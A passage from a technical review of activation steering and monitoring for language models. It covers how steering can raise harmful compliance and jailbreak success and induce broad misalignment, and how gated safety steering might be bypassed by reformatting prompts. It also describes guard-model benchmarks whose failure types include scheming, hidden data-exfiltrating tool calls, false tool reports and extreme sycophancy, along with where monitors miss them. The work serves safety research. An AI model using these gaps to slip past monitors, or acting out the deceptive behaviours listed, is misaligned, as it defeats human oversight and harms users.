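More fitting data won't fix this, because most of the vectors fitted on 150 pairs already had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the corresponding vector fitted on 500. An unreliable vector is therefore usually a stable average of differences that point in conflicting directions, not a noisy estimate of a good direction.

Changing the fitting prompts didn't help much either. Braun tried seven formats, some of which added instructions or worked examples that encouraged or discouraged the trait. Cosine similarities between the resulting vectors were as low as 0.07, but no format was consistently better than the others. Steering shifted the model's behaviour the wrong way on 29% to 43% of prompts, depending on the format. The formats differed more on individual prompts than on average. For some pairs of formats, the prompts on which one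 vector worked well tended to be those on which the other worked badly. This fits Venkatesh and Kurapath's argument that very different vectors can look equally good in a behavioural test.

The comparison of formats also weakens the case that agreement in direction causes reliable steering. Adding instructions made the differences agree much more closely but didn't improve the steering, probably because the pairs then share the same contrast between two instructions, so their differences look alike whether or not they capture the trait. A developer can use Braun's measures to compare traits within one prompt format, but a high score alone doesn't guarantee a good steering vector. Braun acknowledges that the findings are correlational, and they come from one small model and one-token answers.

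### Too weak or too strong

A developer with a weak vector can increase the steering strength. If disagreement has shrunk *s* to a quarter of the typical difference's length, multiplying it by four makes up for this. But this also strengthens the steering on prompts where the vector has the opposite effect, and it moves every activation further from what the later layers normally process. The proof that no prompt produces a steered activation holds at any strength, so the only way to find out what strength is too high is by experiment.

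Very small steering changes may have almost no effect. *The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found "activation plateaus", regions within which moving an activation hardly changes the output. Large changes can produce degenerate text. The useful range lies between these extremes, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues' theory suggests that it differs from prompt to prompt.

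The range of settings at which steering works can be narrow. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) told Llama-3.3-70B in a malicious system prompt to be deceptive or dismissive, and steered it towards honesty or compassion. They chose the layer and strength that improved the trait most while keeping the text at least 90% as coherent as normal. For compassion, a constant vector worked best at layer 29 of 80, and at high strengths the text became incoherent when they steered beyond layer 30.

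Even at the chosen settings, the constant vector lowered the model's scores on three tests of general ability. It also made the model repeat itself more as conversations went on, and its replies became less coherent over ten turns of compassion steering. Testing only single replies would have shown much less of this damage.

### Harmless steering and harmful requests

Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, measured a more serious side effect. They steered three open chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using two vectors fitted only to harmless prompts. One vector was meant to reduce refusals of innocent requests, and the other to make the model reply in JSON, a structured data format. Refusals of innocent requests fell on every model, and the share of replies in valid JSON rose by 6 to 13 percentage points.

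The models then received the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, with no jailbreak. With the compliance vector, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 38.5% of them harmfully, up from 2%. With the JSON vector, Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 11.5% harmfully, up from 0%, although formatting has nothing to do with safety. The tradeoff was especially bad for Llama-3 because it had refused only two of 100 innocent requests before steering, which left few needless refusals to remove.

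Steering also made jailbreaks more effective. One automated attack succeeded against Llama-2 77% of the time without steering, 95% with the compliance vector and 89% with the JSON vector. The success rates of two other attacks rose by 4 to 14 percentage points, but Xiong and colleagues tested those on only 50 requests, so the smallest increase is two requests.

Xiong and colleagues give two explanations for these results. One is that the first few words of a chat model's reply tend to determine whether it refuses, and the vectors changed the next-token probabilities most at that point. Once a reply has begun as an answer or a JSON object, the model tends to continue that way.

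The other explanation is that steering moves the activations of harmful prompts towards those of harmless ones. With either vector, about 60% of the steered harmful prompts crossed to the harmless side of a boundary at a late layer. But the researchers drew this boundary on a two-dimensional t-SNE map of the activations, and t-SNE distorts large distances, so the 60% is only a rough indication.

If steering does have this effect, it also matters for monitors. Adding a constant vector *v* with strength α changes the logit of a linear probe with weights *w* at the steered layer by α(*w*·*v*) on every prompt. AUROC would stay the same, as with the score shifts that Shire and Kim found after model updates, but if the change is negative, harmful prompts could drop below a threshold that the operator set without steering.

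Steering with any vector may cause part of the damage, since Xiong and colleagues cite evidence that random vectors can also weaken refusals. In a preliminary test, they fitted a vector to a mixture of harmless and harmful prompts, which reduced the side effect and kept the benefit on harmless requests. This is encouraging, but it requires the developer to anticipate the side effect.

### Steering that causes broad misalignment

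Fine-tuning a model on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave harmfully in unrelated areas, an effect called emergent misalignment. Cao, Lou and colleagues (*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, 2026) tested whether steering can do the same. They built a vector from the changes that insecure-code training made to Qwen3.5-27B's activations, then added it to the original model's activations.

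The original model almost never gave harmful answers. The steered model gave them in all 16 categories of harmful request in two public benchmarks, and overall more often than the fine-tuned model. Vectors from training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports also increased harmful answers. As the researchers raised the steering strength, the share of harmful answers rose and then fell as the text degenerated. Some of this fall occurred because they counted only coherent answers.

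The result is less surprising than Xiong and colleagues' because the vector came from training that was already known to cause broad harm. The main experiments also steered with three times the average change in activations, which may be why steering had a stronger effect than the fine-tuning itself. Because the benchmarks consist of harmful requests, a model that had only stopped refusing would score much like one that had become malicious. Still, the experiment shows that a vector from narrow fine-tuning can have very broad effects, so testing it only on coding prompts would not be enough.

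### Straight and curved paths

A steering vector moves activations in a straight line, even if the model's natural activations lie along a curve. Sarfati and colleagues studied this by giving Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution. The model has a separate token for each number from 0 to 999, so the researchers could measure the mean and spread of its predictions exactly.

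They varied the mean from 300 to 700 and kept the standard deviation at 100. The resulting activations lay along a smooth curve. The researchers then tried to move the model's predictions from a mean of 300 to a mean of 500 in two ways:

1. Straight steering. Subtract the average activation for 300 from the average for 700, and add half of the result.
2. Curved steering. Fit a smooth curve through the average activations for means between 300 and 700, and move along it.

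By the time straight steering had moved the mean prediction to 500, the predictions were far too spread out, whereas curved steering kept their standard deviation close to 100. Checking only the mean would not have revealed this difference. A model evenly split between a mean of 300 and a mean of 700 would also predict 500 on average, but with a standard deviation of about 224.

The comparison favours the curve, because the researchers fitted it to activations for intermediate means but fitted the straight vector only to the two ends. A straight vector fitted from 300 to 500 would bring the average activation to the right place by construction. The straight vector fails when it is fitted for a large change and then halved to get a smaller one. Developers do much the same whenever they adjust the strength of a steering vector, so the problem still matters in practice.

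A probe trained on the same activations to tell a mean of 300 from a mean of 350 also became less accurate on pairs of means further along the curve. Steering along a direction taken from probes spread out the predictions too. Steering that followed the changing directions of many probes kept the spread roughly constant, but only for means between 300 and 500.

These experiments involve numbers and mostly use a very small model. A trait like honesty has no obvious scale of intermediate values from which to collect activations, and Sarfati and colleagues leave open the extension to ordinary language.

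### Larger models and less familiar settings

*A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* (2024) points out that researchers usually test a steering method on datasets made for that method, where it does well, and often omit established benchmarks. Tan and colleagues avoided this by using a shared collection of datasets, as did Braun, but both tested only one-token answers from small models.

Herbster and colleagues tested larger models and longer replies, and their results are more favourable to steering. They fitted an honesty direction to only 50 scenarios in which the model had made a mistake and a user asked about it. They then applied it in quite different settings, using two methods that steer only the tokens whose activations fall on the dishonest side of a boundary. The table gives the range of results across the two methods for Llama-3.3-70B.

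| Setting | Measure | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASK, a public honesty benchmark | Honesty score | 53.6% | 75.5–81.2% |
| Among Us, a game in which impostors lie to the other players | Games the impostors lost | 49% | 80–95% |
| A model fine-tuned on risky financial data | MASK honesty score | 46.2% | 74.6–79.4% |

The direction also helped an automated investigator uncover behaviours that developers had trained models to hide. The investigator succeeded about 80% to 90% of the time, compared with about 40% using an earlier honesty-steering tool. But in Cooney and colleagues' tests, probes mostly failed to detect lies that models had been trained to tell. Both results could be right, because steering every reply towards honesty doesn't require detecting which replies are lies.

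The results in the table are still averages, which can hide changes in opposite directions. A gain of 28 points on MASK could mean that 28% of replies became honest, or that 35% did while 7% became dishonest. In Among Us, the researchers steered only the impostors, and an impostor that played worse for any reason other than being more honest would also lose more often.

Steering only dishonest-looking tokens did not always leave unrelated prompts unaffected. On Llama, the activations of ordinary benchmark questions lay near the honesty boundary or on the dishonest side of it, so both methods steered some of them. One method barely moves activations that are close to the boundary, but the other moves each one to a fixed point on the honest side. The model's general ability declined with the second method.

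## Steering that first checks whether an input resembles its data

One way to limit the damage that steering does to unrelated prompts is to check each input first, and to steer only if it resembles the data used to fit the intervention. Most methods that do this have the same form:

new activation = old activation + strength × gate × (mapped activation − old activation)

The mapped activation is where a steering vector or map would move the original activation. The gate is a number from 0 to 1 computed from the original activation. A gate of 1 applies the full intervention, and a gate of 0 leaves the model's computation unchanged. For example, suppose the map would move a coordinate from 10 to 4. With a strength of 1 and a gate of 0.25, the coordinate moves a quarter of the way, to 8.5.

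Switching steering off on unfamiliar inputs is a sensible default for protecting a model's ordinary abilities. It is more questionable for a safety intervention, because the steering would also switch off on new kinds of attack.

### Four ways to measure resemblance

*AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual gate for steering a model towards refusal. It steers only if the similarity between a prompt's activation and the centre of the activations of known malicious prompts exceeds a threshold. CAST (Lee and colleagues, 2025) works roughly this way. Cosine similarity ignores the activation's length, so a gate that uses it can open for an activation far outside the data.

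A bounding-box gate opens only if each coordinate of the activation is within its own lower and upper limits. An ellipsoid gate opens if the activation's Mahalanobis distance from the centre of the harmful examples is below a threshold.

In an invented example with two coordinates, harmful activations are centred at (3, 3), with a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate and a correlation of 0.9 between them.

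| Gate | Opens if | (4, 4) | (4, 2) | (30, 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | cosine with the centre is above 0.9 | open | open | open |
| Box | each coordinate is between 1 and 5 | open | open | closed |
| Ellipsoid | Mahalanobis distance is below 2.45 | open | closed | closed |

The point (4, 2) is only one standard deviation from the centre in each coordinate, but its Mahalanobis distance is 4.5 because the two coordinates normally rise together.

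A nearest-neighbour gate measures an activation's distance to stored examples instead of to a centre, which suits data that form several clusters. Suppose harmful activations form two tight clusters at (0, 0) and (10, 0). An ellipsoid around both has its centre at (5, 0), so a gate based on it would allow steering there even though there are no data nearby. A nearest-neighbour gate would block steering at that point because the closest examples are about 5 units away.

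Boxes can be too loose, as the table shows, but with thousands of coordinates they can also be too tight. If each coordinate's limits contained 99.9% of harmful activations and 4,096 coordinates varied independently, only 1.7% of new harmful activations would fall within all the limits. Real coordinates are correlated, so the true share would be higher.

### Conditioned Activation Transport

Chrabąszcz and colleagues tested boxes and ellipsoids on two image generators, Z-Image and Infinity. Their method, Conditioned Activation Transport (CAT), computes a separate gate at each steered layer because an unsafe concept may appear only in the activations of later layers.

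They fitted it to 2,300 pairs of prompts that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote to be as similar as possible apart from the harm. One pair describes a spiderweb tattoo on someone's elbow, with and without a swastika in the centre. The pairs cover 23 kinds of content, including self-harm, counterfeiting and bullying. Using such similar pairs should stop a map or gate from learning incidental differences in subject, much as matched training data helped McKenzie and colleagues' probes.

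CAT's map is a small neural network. To show why a linear map might not be enough, the researchers drew four pairs of shapes in two dimensions and tried to move the "unsafe" points onto the "safe" ones:

- Two round clouds in different places. A steering vector, a linear map that rescales and shifts each coordinate, and the network all succeeded.
- A horizontal oval and a vertical oval with the same centre. The steering vector was nearly zero because the means were equal. The linear map squashed the points into a thin strip, and the network succeeded.
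- A crescent and a round cloud. The linear map shrank the crescent but could not unbend it, while the network could.
- Four clusters, two of which had to move inwards and two outwards. One average push suited none of them, but the network moved each cluster correctly.

The oval example doesn't require a rotation, though the researchers conclude that it does. If the first oval has standard deviations of 4 and 1 and the second has 1 and 4, dividing the first coordinate by 4 and multiplying the second by 4 turns the first oval into the second. A map that rescales each coordinate can do this, so its failure probably came from the way the researchers fitted it. The crescent and the four clusters are better evidence for a nonlinear map, but none of the four examples tests a gate.

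For the main test, the researchers held out a tenth of the pairs and used another model, ShieldGemma, to judge the images. When the image models ran on the unsafe prompts without steering, ShieldGemma judged 34% of Z-Image's images and 32% of Infinity's to be unsafe. The researchers measured quality on harmless prompts with CLIP, which scores how well an image matches its description. Infinity's CLIP score without steering was 0.33. The table gives Infinity's results at the steering strength the researchers selected for each combination.

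| Map | No gate: unsafe, CLIP | Box: unsafe, CLIP | Ellipsoid: unsafe, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 12.2%, 0.32 | 21.3%, 0.31 | 13.5%, 0.32 |
| Linear map | 0.0%, 0.07 | 13.5%, 0.25 | 2.6%, 0.16 |
| CAT's network | 2.2%, 0.18 | 4.8%, 0.32 | 10.0%, 0.30 |

The ungated linear map produced no unsafe images because its output was little more than noise. Both gates restored some of the quality but also increased the number of unsafe images. Combining CAT's network with a box looks best, with few unsafe images and almost no loss of quality.

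However, that result required training the network with a penalty of weight 0.5 for changing safe activations. With a weight of 0.25 or 0.75, the same box let through 21% to 31% unsafe images, depending on the strength. Nothing about the method explains why only 0.5 should work.

On Z-Image, the ellipsoid gate failed completely. The share of unsafe images was 34.8% for every map at every strength, and the score for each of the six categories of harm did not change either. The gate probably never opened on the held-out unsafe prompts, even though Gemini had written them together with the training prompts. There were fewer examples than coordinates, which may have made the estimated Mahalanobis distances of new activations too large.

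Another gate on Z-Image used a Gaussian model of each class and opened, allowing steering, when an activation was more likely to be unsafe than safe. With the linear map, it left 33% to 34% of images unsafe, while CLIP scores on harmless prompts dropped to between 0.07 and 0.22, exactly as they did without a gate. Either the gate opened on harmless prompts and stayed closed on harmful ones, or the evaluation contained a mistake.

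The best result on Z-Image came from CAT's network without a gate, applied at full strength and trained without the penalty. It reduced unsafe images to 1.7% with a CLIP score of 0.33, close to the original 0.35. When a map already leaves harmless activations almost unchanged, a gate can do little more to preserve image quality.

### COBRAS and its support score

The gates in CAT are either open or closed. Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, fade the steering out instead. Their method, COBRAS, moves an activation towards examples of desired behaviour and away from examples of undesired behaviour. It changes only the activation's direction and not its length, so it measures distances as angles. It computes the gate as follows:

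1. For each stored example at angle *d* from the new activation *x*, compute a closeness of exp(−*d*²/2*b*), where *b* controls how quickly closeness falls with distance.
2. Add up the closeness to all undesired examples and, separately, to all desired ones. The examples have weights that come from fitting a transport from one group to the other.
3. Multiply the two sums and take the negative logarithm. The result, *u*(*x*), is higher when the data give less support.
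4. Find the rank *r*, which is the share of reference prompts with a lower *u* than the new one.
5. Set the gate to min{1, (1 − *r*)/(1 − *p*)}, where *p* is a setting called coverage.

With *p* = 0.9, a prompt with a rank of 0.9 or less gets full steering. At a rank of 0.95, steering has half its usual strength (0.05/0.1). A prompt with less support than every reference prompt gets no steering. The software computes the gate once, at the last token of the prompt, and uses it for the whole reply.

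Dalili and colleagues fitted COBRAS and three other methods to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that test whether models repeat common falsehoods. They then measured accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. They also built a simpler nearest-neighbour gate that works with any steering method and measures the distance to the 32nd-nearest undesired example. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. The TruthfulQA score is the share of answers that judge models rate as both true and informative.

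| Method | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 43.0% | 48.7% | 61.6% |
| Difference of means | 61.0% | 15.8% | 59.8% |
| – with nearest-neighbour gate | 58.6% | 48.9% | 61.6% |
| ODESteer | 62.5% | 20.4% | 60.4% |
| – with nearest-neighbour gate | 58.2% | 49.5% | 61.6% |
| SphericalSteer | 63.5% | 1.0% | 45.5% |
| – with nearest-neighbour gate | 61.7% | 47.3% | 61.6% |
| COBRAS | 68.1% | 1.3% | 48.5% |
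| – with nearest-neighbour gate | 63.6% | 47.7% | 61.6% |
| – with support gate, *p* = 0.8 | 64.8% | 48.6% | 61.6% |

Without a gate, two of the methods that did best on TruthfulQA destroyed the model's ability to do school maths. The same nearest-neighbour gate brought all four close to the unsteered accuracy on both tests, and cost between 1.8 and 4.5 points on TruthfulQA. This is the best evidence that checking for resemblance protects abilities unrelated to the steering. (COBRAS's headline score of 68.1% is for the ungated version, so one can't have it together with the preserved maths.)

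GSM8K and MMLU were easy to recognise as unfamiliar because their prompts contained five worked examples, in formats that TruthfulQA doesn't use. Dalili and colleagues also tried two sets of general knowledge questions, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, in the TruthfulQA format. With *p* = 0.7, the support gate kept an average of 85% of the steering strength on TruthfulQA, 50% on Natural Questions, 31% on TriviaQA, 7% on GSM8K and none on MMLU. The 85% follows from the formula, since the reference prompts are TruthfulQA questions. The other figures reflect both subject and format, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

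Raising the coverage *p* from 0.6 to 0.9 on Llama increased the TruthfulQA score from 62.1% to 66.3% but reduced accuracy from 49.7% to 43.6% on GSM8K and from 66.9% to 60.3% on Natural Questions. On Qwen2.5-7B, changing the coverage made almost no difference.

The nearest-neighbour gate is much more sensitive to its settings. It multiplies the steering by 1/[1 + (ρ/ρ₀)²⁰⁰], where ρ is the new activation's distance and ρ₀ is a reference distance. An activation 1% closer than ρ₀ gets 88% of the steering, and one 1% further away gets 12%. By default, ρ₀ is the 98th percentile of the distances among the undesired examples. Raising ρ₀ to the 99.5th percentile lowered Llama's GSM8K accuracy from 47.5% to 11.6%. On Mistral-7B, the default blocked most of the useful steering and gave a TruthfulQA score of 42.7%. The 99.5th percentile raised that score to 59.5% without harming GSM8K accuracy. A developer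 would therefore have to tune the gate for each model using unfamiliar test inputs.

Part of this sensitivity comes from the calibration data. The stored examples are questions with answers, but the gate operates on questions alone. Even a typical TruthfulQA question was therefore at the 96th percentile of the reference distances, and a typical GSM8K question was at the 99.2nd, which leaves little room for a threshold between them. The support gate avoids this problem by using questions as its reference data.

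### Gates for single tokens and coordinates

A probe can also serve as the gate. In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026) train a logistic regression at each layer to distinguish undesired text from neutral text, and use its score at each token as the gate. Steering can then be strong on an insulting phrase and weak on the rest of the sentence.

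The gate was trained on 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences from the public RealToxicityPrompts collection and tested on toxic prompts from a different collection. Each method's reported score is the lowest toxicity it reached while keeping the loss of fluency and general knowledge within fixed limits. With a difference-of-means vector, adding the gate reduced toxicity from 14.2% to 9.8% on Qwen2.5-7B, and it also helped on two smaller models. The improvement comes from stronger steering, which stays within the limits because the gate leaves harmless text alone. At the standard strength, adding the gate slightly increased toxicity, so it withheld some steering that was needed.

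This gate is a linear probe, which, unlike a support score, doesn't measure an input's distance from the data. It can therefore apply full steering or none to a very unfamiliar input.

*GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) adds a gate for each coordinate. A check made in advance excludes coordinates whose values hardly differ between undesired and desired text. A second check, run at every token, allows a coordinate to be steered only if its current value is more likely under a Gaussian fitted to the undesired text than under one fitted to the desired text. On Gemma-3 4B, the share of toxic continuations was 6.5% without steering, 3.5% with the token-level gate alone and 0.5% with the coordinate gates added, under similar limits on how much ability the model could lose.

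They compared this second check with a range gate, a one-dimensional support check that steers a coordinate only if its value is within 2.5 standard deviations of the mean for undesired text. The likelihood comparison did better in all eight combinations of model, task and token-level gate, because the range gate also steers values that are typical of both desired and undesired text.

Far from the data, the likelihood gate could be open where the range gate is closed. Suppose that toxic text has a mean of 2 on some coordinate, non-toxic text has a mean of −2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. At a value of 12, the range gate is closed, but the likelihood gate is open because 12 is closer to the toxic mean. If the standard deviation of non-toxic text were 2 instead, the likelihood gate would also be closed, because the wider distribution has the higher density that far out. So with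 the likelihood gate, whether an extreme value gets steered depends on which group varies more.

### Correcting the activation instead of switching off

*DiMaS* (2026), which steers models that control robots, avoids unfamiliar activations without giving up on steering. It replaces each activation with the nearest one in its fitting data and then applies its steering map, so the map never has to extrapolate. But two very different inputs with the same nearest neighbour get the same mapped activation, so steering at full strength removes whatever distinguished them at that layer. *DiMaS* also uses a linear probe to decide whether to steer, but the probe only checks whether the desired feature is absent.

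*In-Distribution Steering* (2025) sets the steering strength by checking where the activation will end up. It uses the largest strength that keeps the steered activation inside an ellipsoid around the desired examples or, if none does, the strength that gets closest. An unfamiliar input therefore still gets steered. The check protects against pushing too far, but it doesn't show that the direction was right for that input.

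### Harmful inputs that the gate does not recognise

Measuring how much a gate reduces protection requires harmful prompts unlike the fitting data, a record of how far the gate opened on each, and the share of harmful replies with and without the gate. None of these studies reports all three. Dalili and colleagues tested their gates on maths, exam and general knowledge questions, where steering should switch off, and ran their main toxicity test without a gate. Chrabąszcz and colleagues drew their test and training prompts from the same collection. They acknowledge that an unfamiliar or adapted prompt might bypass their steering.

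Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues came closest to a direct test by using a second collection of toxic prompts. Their gate evidently opened often enough to reduce toxicity, which is encouraging. But the gate is a classifier and does not check whether an input resembles its data, and toxic language is easier to recognise than a disguised request. The result for the ellipsoid gate on Z-Image is discouraging, because that gate seems to have closed on harmful prompts that differed little from its data.

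Attackers could exploit a gate that weakens steering on unfamiliar inputs. If a prompt's format is enough to make the gate do this, an attacker might switch off a safety intervention by adding a few worked examples before the request. Nobody has tested this on COBRAS, but many jailbreaks already put a request in an unusual format.

Sheng and colleagues instead try to leave activations unchanged when they resemble those from harmless prompts. Their steering term is Δ*h*, where *h* is the activation and Δ is a matrix. They constrain Δ so that Δ*h* is close to zero for harmless training prompts, then fit it so that Δ*h* is close to a refusal vector for malicious ones. An activation can be steered without being near those of the malicious examples. They report that this induced refusals more reliably than earlier steering methods across a wide range of jailbreaks, while largely preserving the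 model's usefulness.

This is a better default for safety, but it doesn't guarantee that an unfamiliar attack will be steered. As with a linear probe, a component in a direction where neither group of training prompts varied has no effect. Because Δ*h* is linear, reversing the sign of a component also reverses its push. If malicious training prompts have a value of +1 in some direction where harmless ones have 0, that component would push a new prompt with −1 there away from refusal.

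A developer could also keep the check and change what happens when an input doesn't resemble the data. If the steering is for truthfulness or style, the unsteered model can answer. If it is for safety, the system could treat the mismatch as a warning and send the input to a separate monitor.

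## Detectors of unfamiliar inputs tested alongside monitors

Treating an unfamiliar input as a warning works only if harmful inputs tend to look unfamiliar and harmless ones mostly don't. Feng and colleagues tested both conditions with the Misalignment Out Of Distribution (MOOD) benchmark, running a detector of unfamiliar conversations alongside a guard model.

### Monitors trained on a deliberately narrow set

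It is hard to find a failure that is new to an off-the-shelf guard model, because developers train these models on vast safety datasets. Even if researchers found one, developers would probably train the next version on it. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guard models on about 85,000 labelled conversations that left out seven kinds of failure:

- Jailbreaks, such as harmful requests in a simple letter-substitution cipher.
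- False reports about tools. A function call returns an error, and the assistant tells the user that the new playlist is ready.
- Hidden tool calls. A user asks whether 17 is prime, and the assistant also emails the user's data to someone without mentioning it.
- Insecure code, which the assistant supplies without a warning.
- Scheming, in which the assistant's visible reasoning plans to harm the user without getting caught.
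- Extreme sycophancy, such as congratulating a user who claims to have murdered 13 people.
- Controlling replies, which nudge users into behaviour that harms them.

The underlying language models' pretraining data probably included text of all these kinds, so the failures are new only relative to the safety training data. To check whether the guard model's training data contained them, Feng and colleagues had a language model search a sample of it for each failure. It flagged controlling replies in 7.8% of the conversations and each of the other failures in less than 3%. They attributed most of these matches to the searching model's mistakes.

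They then combined the guard model's score with a score for unfamiliarity:

combined score = guard score + λ · unfamiliarity score

The unfamiliarity score was the Mahalanobis distance from safe training conversations, perplexity, or an average of the two after rescaling. Perplexity is high when a language model, here one fine-tuned on the safe conversations, assigns low probability to the words in a conversation. The researchers tuned λ without using any of the seven new failures, choosing the largest value that did not reduce recall on unsafe conversations of the familiar kind.

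### How much the detectors added

The table shows recall at 1% FPR for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google.

| Conversations | Guard model | With distance | With distance and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling replies | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
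| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| False reports about tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Average of all eight | 38.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The paper's headline result is a rise in average recall from 38.8% to 45.7%, but this average includes familiar unsafe conversations, which aren't evidence about new failures. For the seven new kinds alone, recall rises from 31.3% to 39.2%, a slightly larger improvement, though recall is lower both before and after.

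Every version missed more than 90% of the failures involving insecure code and both kinds of tool deception. On insecure code and false reports about tools, the combination with the highest average recall did no better than flagging 1% of conversations at random, which would catch about 1% of the failures.

The benefit also depends on how many false alarms an operator can accept. At a 0.5% FPR, adding detectors improved average recall by only 1 to 2 points. At 2%, adding distance raised it from 44% to 56%. (The same set of results puts the best combination at 44.8% for a 1% FPR, not 45.7%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

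Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment on six models. Adding both detectors improved results by 5 to 8 points on five of them but by only 0.4 on the largest Gemma model. They also report that a small guard model with detectors can match one 20 times its size without them. Among the Qwen models, the 1.5-billion-parameter version with both detectors averaged 36.7%, compared with 36.0% for the 32-billion-parameter version alone. The claim doesn't hold for Gemma, where the smallest model with both detectors reached 34.8% and the largest alone reached 40.4%.

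A developer might prefer to give the guard model more varied training data. To test this, the researchers added six of the seven failure sets to the training data and measured recall on the seventh. Some recall would come from one set resembling another, so they compared the result with the share of failures caught by at least one of six models, each trained with just one extra set. On Gemma 2 9B, training on all six extra sets together raised recall on scheming from 58% to 82% and on hidden tool calls from 24% to 41%. Recall on sycophancy changed little, recall on jailbreaks fell, and recall on insecure code was still only 2%.

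### Why distance helped with some failures and not others

Feng and colleagues looked for an explanation in the activations of their largest Qwen guard model. Controlling and sycophantic replies fell along the same line as familiar conversations, so measuring distance added little. Tool deception and insecure code lay well away from that line, and measuring distance produced the largest relative improvement for them.

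Relative improvement makes small gains look large when recall starts at zero. On that model, adding distance raised recall from 0% to 3.2% on insecure code and from 32% to 54% on jailbreaks. The picture explains why distance found little new in sycophantic replies, but not why the monitor still missed 97% of the insecure code if that code looked so unfamiliar.

This may be partly because the rule adds the two scores. In an invented example, λ is 0.1 and the threshold is 2. An ordinary safe conversation has a guard score of −6 and a distance of 70, for a total of 1. A conversation with a deceptive tool call has a distance of 95, but the guard model scores it −9 because tool calls in its training data were always safe, so the total is only 0.5. The deceptive conversation is much less familiar than the safe one, yet its total is further below the threshold.

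Flagging an input when either score is too high would avoid this, but the two checks would then have to split the permitted false alarms between them. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) use such a rule in *VLA-FAIL* to predict robot failures. They point out that a robot in an unfamiliar state may still succeed, while some failures involve nothing visibly unusual, so their system raises an alarm if the Mahalanobis distance is too large or if the robot's successive plans contradict each other. Each check alone did well on some tasks and worse on others, and the two together were more reliable across tasks.

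Perplexity has a different weakness because it is averaged over the whole conversation, which works well for sycophancy, where flattering words appear throughout the reply, but less well when only a few words are unusual. In one of the tool conversations, a user asks for a pizza and the assistant calls a mortgage calculator. Nearly every word is ordinary, so the average hides the few unusual ones, much as mean pooling hides a short attack in a long prompt. This may be why adding perplexity to distance lowered recall on hidden tool calls from 8.5% to 2.2%.

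The researchers also tried an ensemble of five guard models and used the highest score. They hoped the models would disagree about unfamiliar conversations, so that at least one would give a high score. But the scores were highly correlated, and average recall was 37.1%, slightly below that of a single model. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that ensembles can't fix the basic problem. Classifiers trained on the same labels all learn which label fits an input best, and none learns whether the input belongs with the training data.

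### Harmless conversations in a new language

To measure false alarms, Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. They kept the thresholds that gave a 1% false positive rate on familiar safe conversations.

| Monitor | Average recall | Harmless Swahili flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| With a language model's rating of its own certainty | 41.2% | 1.1% |
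| With perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| With distance | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| With distance and perplexity | 45.7% | 97.8% |
| With distance, refitted with 20 Swahili conversations | 44.8% | 7.6% |

The distance-based monitor flagged almost all of the harmless Swahili but less than 2% of the insecure code. A change of language evidently moves the activations much further than a security flaw does, although only the flaw matters for safety.

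Suppose that an operator handles a million benign conversations and that 1% of them, or 10,000, are in Swahili, the new language. The distance-based monitor flags 9,840 of these. If it also flags 1% of the other 990,000, or 9,900, then the Swahili conversations produce about half of the false alarms. After refitting, it flags 760 of the Swahili conversations.

It may seem surprising that 20 examples can shift a distribution fitted to tens of thousands of conversations. The reason is that Mahalanobis distance is measured in units of spread, and a few remote points increase the spread a great deal. Suppose that 40,000 safe conversations have a variance of 1 in some direction, and that Swahili conversations lie 100 units out. Adding 20 of them raises the variance to about

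1 + (20 / 40,000) × 100² = 6

The new standard deviation is about 2.4, so the distance of a Swahili conversation falls from 100 to about 41.

The refit would also lower the distance of a harmful Swahili conversation. Average recall didn't change, but Feng and colleagues don't report recall on harmful Swahili conversations, where one would expect it to drop. The repair also depends on someone noticing the problem. Thousands of flags in one language are easy to spot, but a hundred small groups of unusual users would be much harder to identify, and each might need its own examples.

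Perplexity may be the better choice for an operator who can't review and refit. On this model, it provided most of the gain in recall with about a ninth of the false alarms on Swahili.

### Unusual processing in "quirky" models

Sometimes a model's internal process is unusual even though the prompt and reply look normal. Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to recognise such cases without knowing in advance what the unusual process is. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested it on models they had trained to answer as well as possible if a prompt mentioned Alice or one of 15 similar characters, and to use a faulty rule of thumb if it mentioned Bob or a similar character.

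The procedure was as follows:

1. Fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on yes/no questions about arithmetic, city populations, sentiment and other subjects, with both groups of characters.
2. Take the easiest quarter of the questions, with four Alice-like characters, as trusted data. Fit the detector to these alone.
3. Test it on the hardest quarter, with 12 new characters from each group, and measure how well it separates Bob-like from Alice-like prompts.

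In an earlier version of the data, every normal prompt mentioned Alice and every quirky one mentioned Bob, so a detector could succeed by recognising a name. Using a wider range of names made detection harder in most cases on Mistral, often by a large margin.

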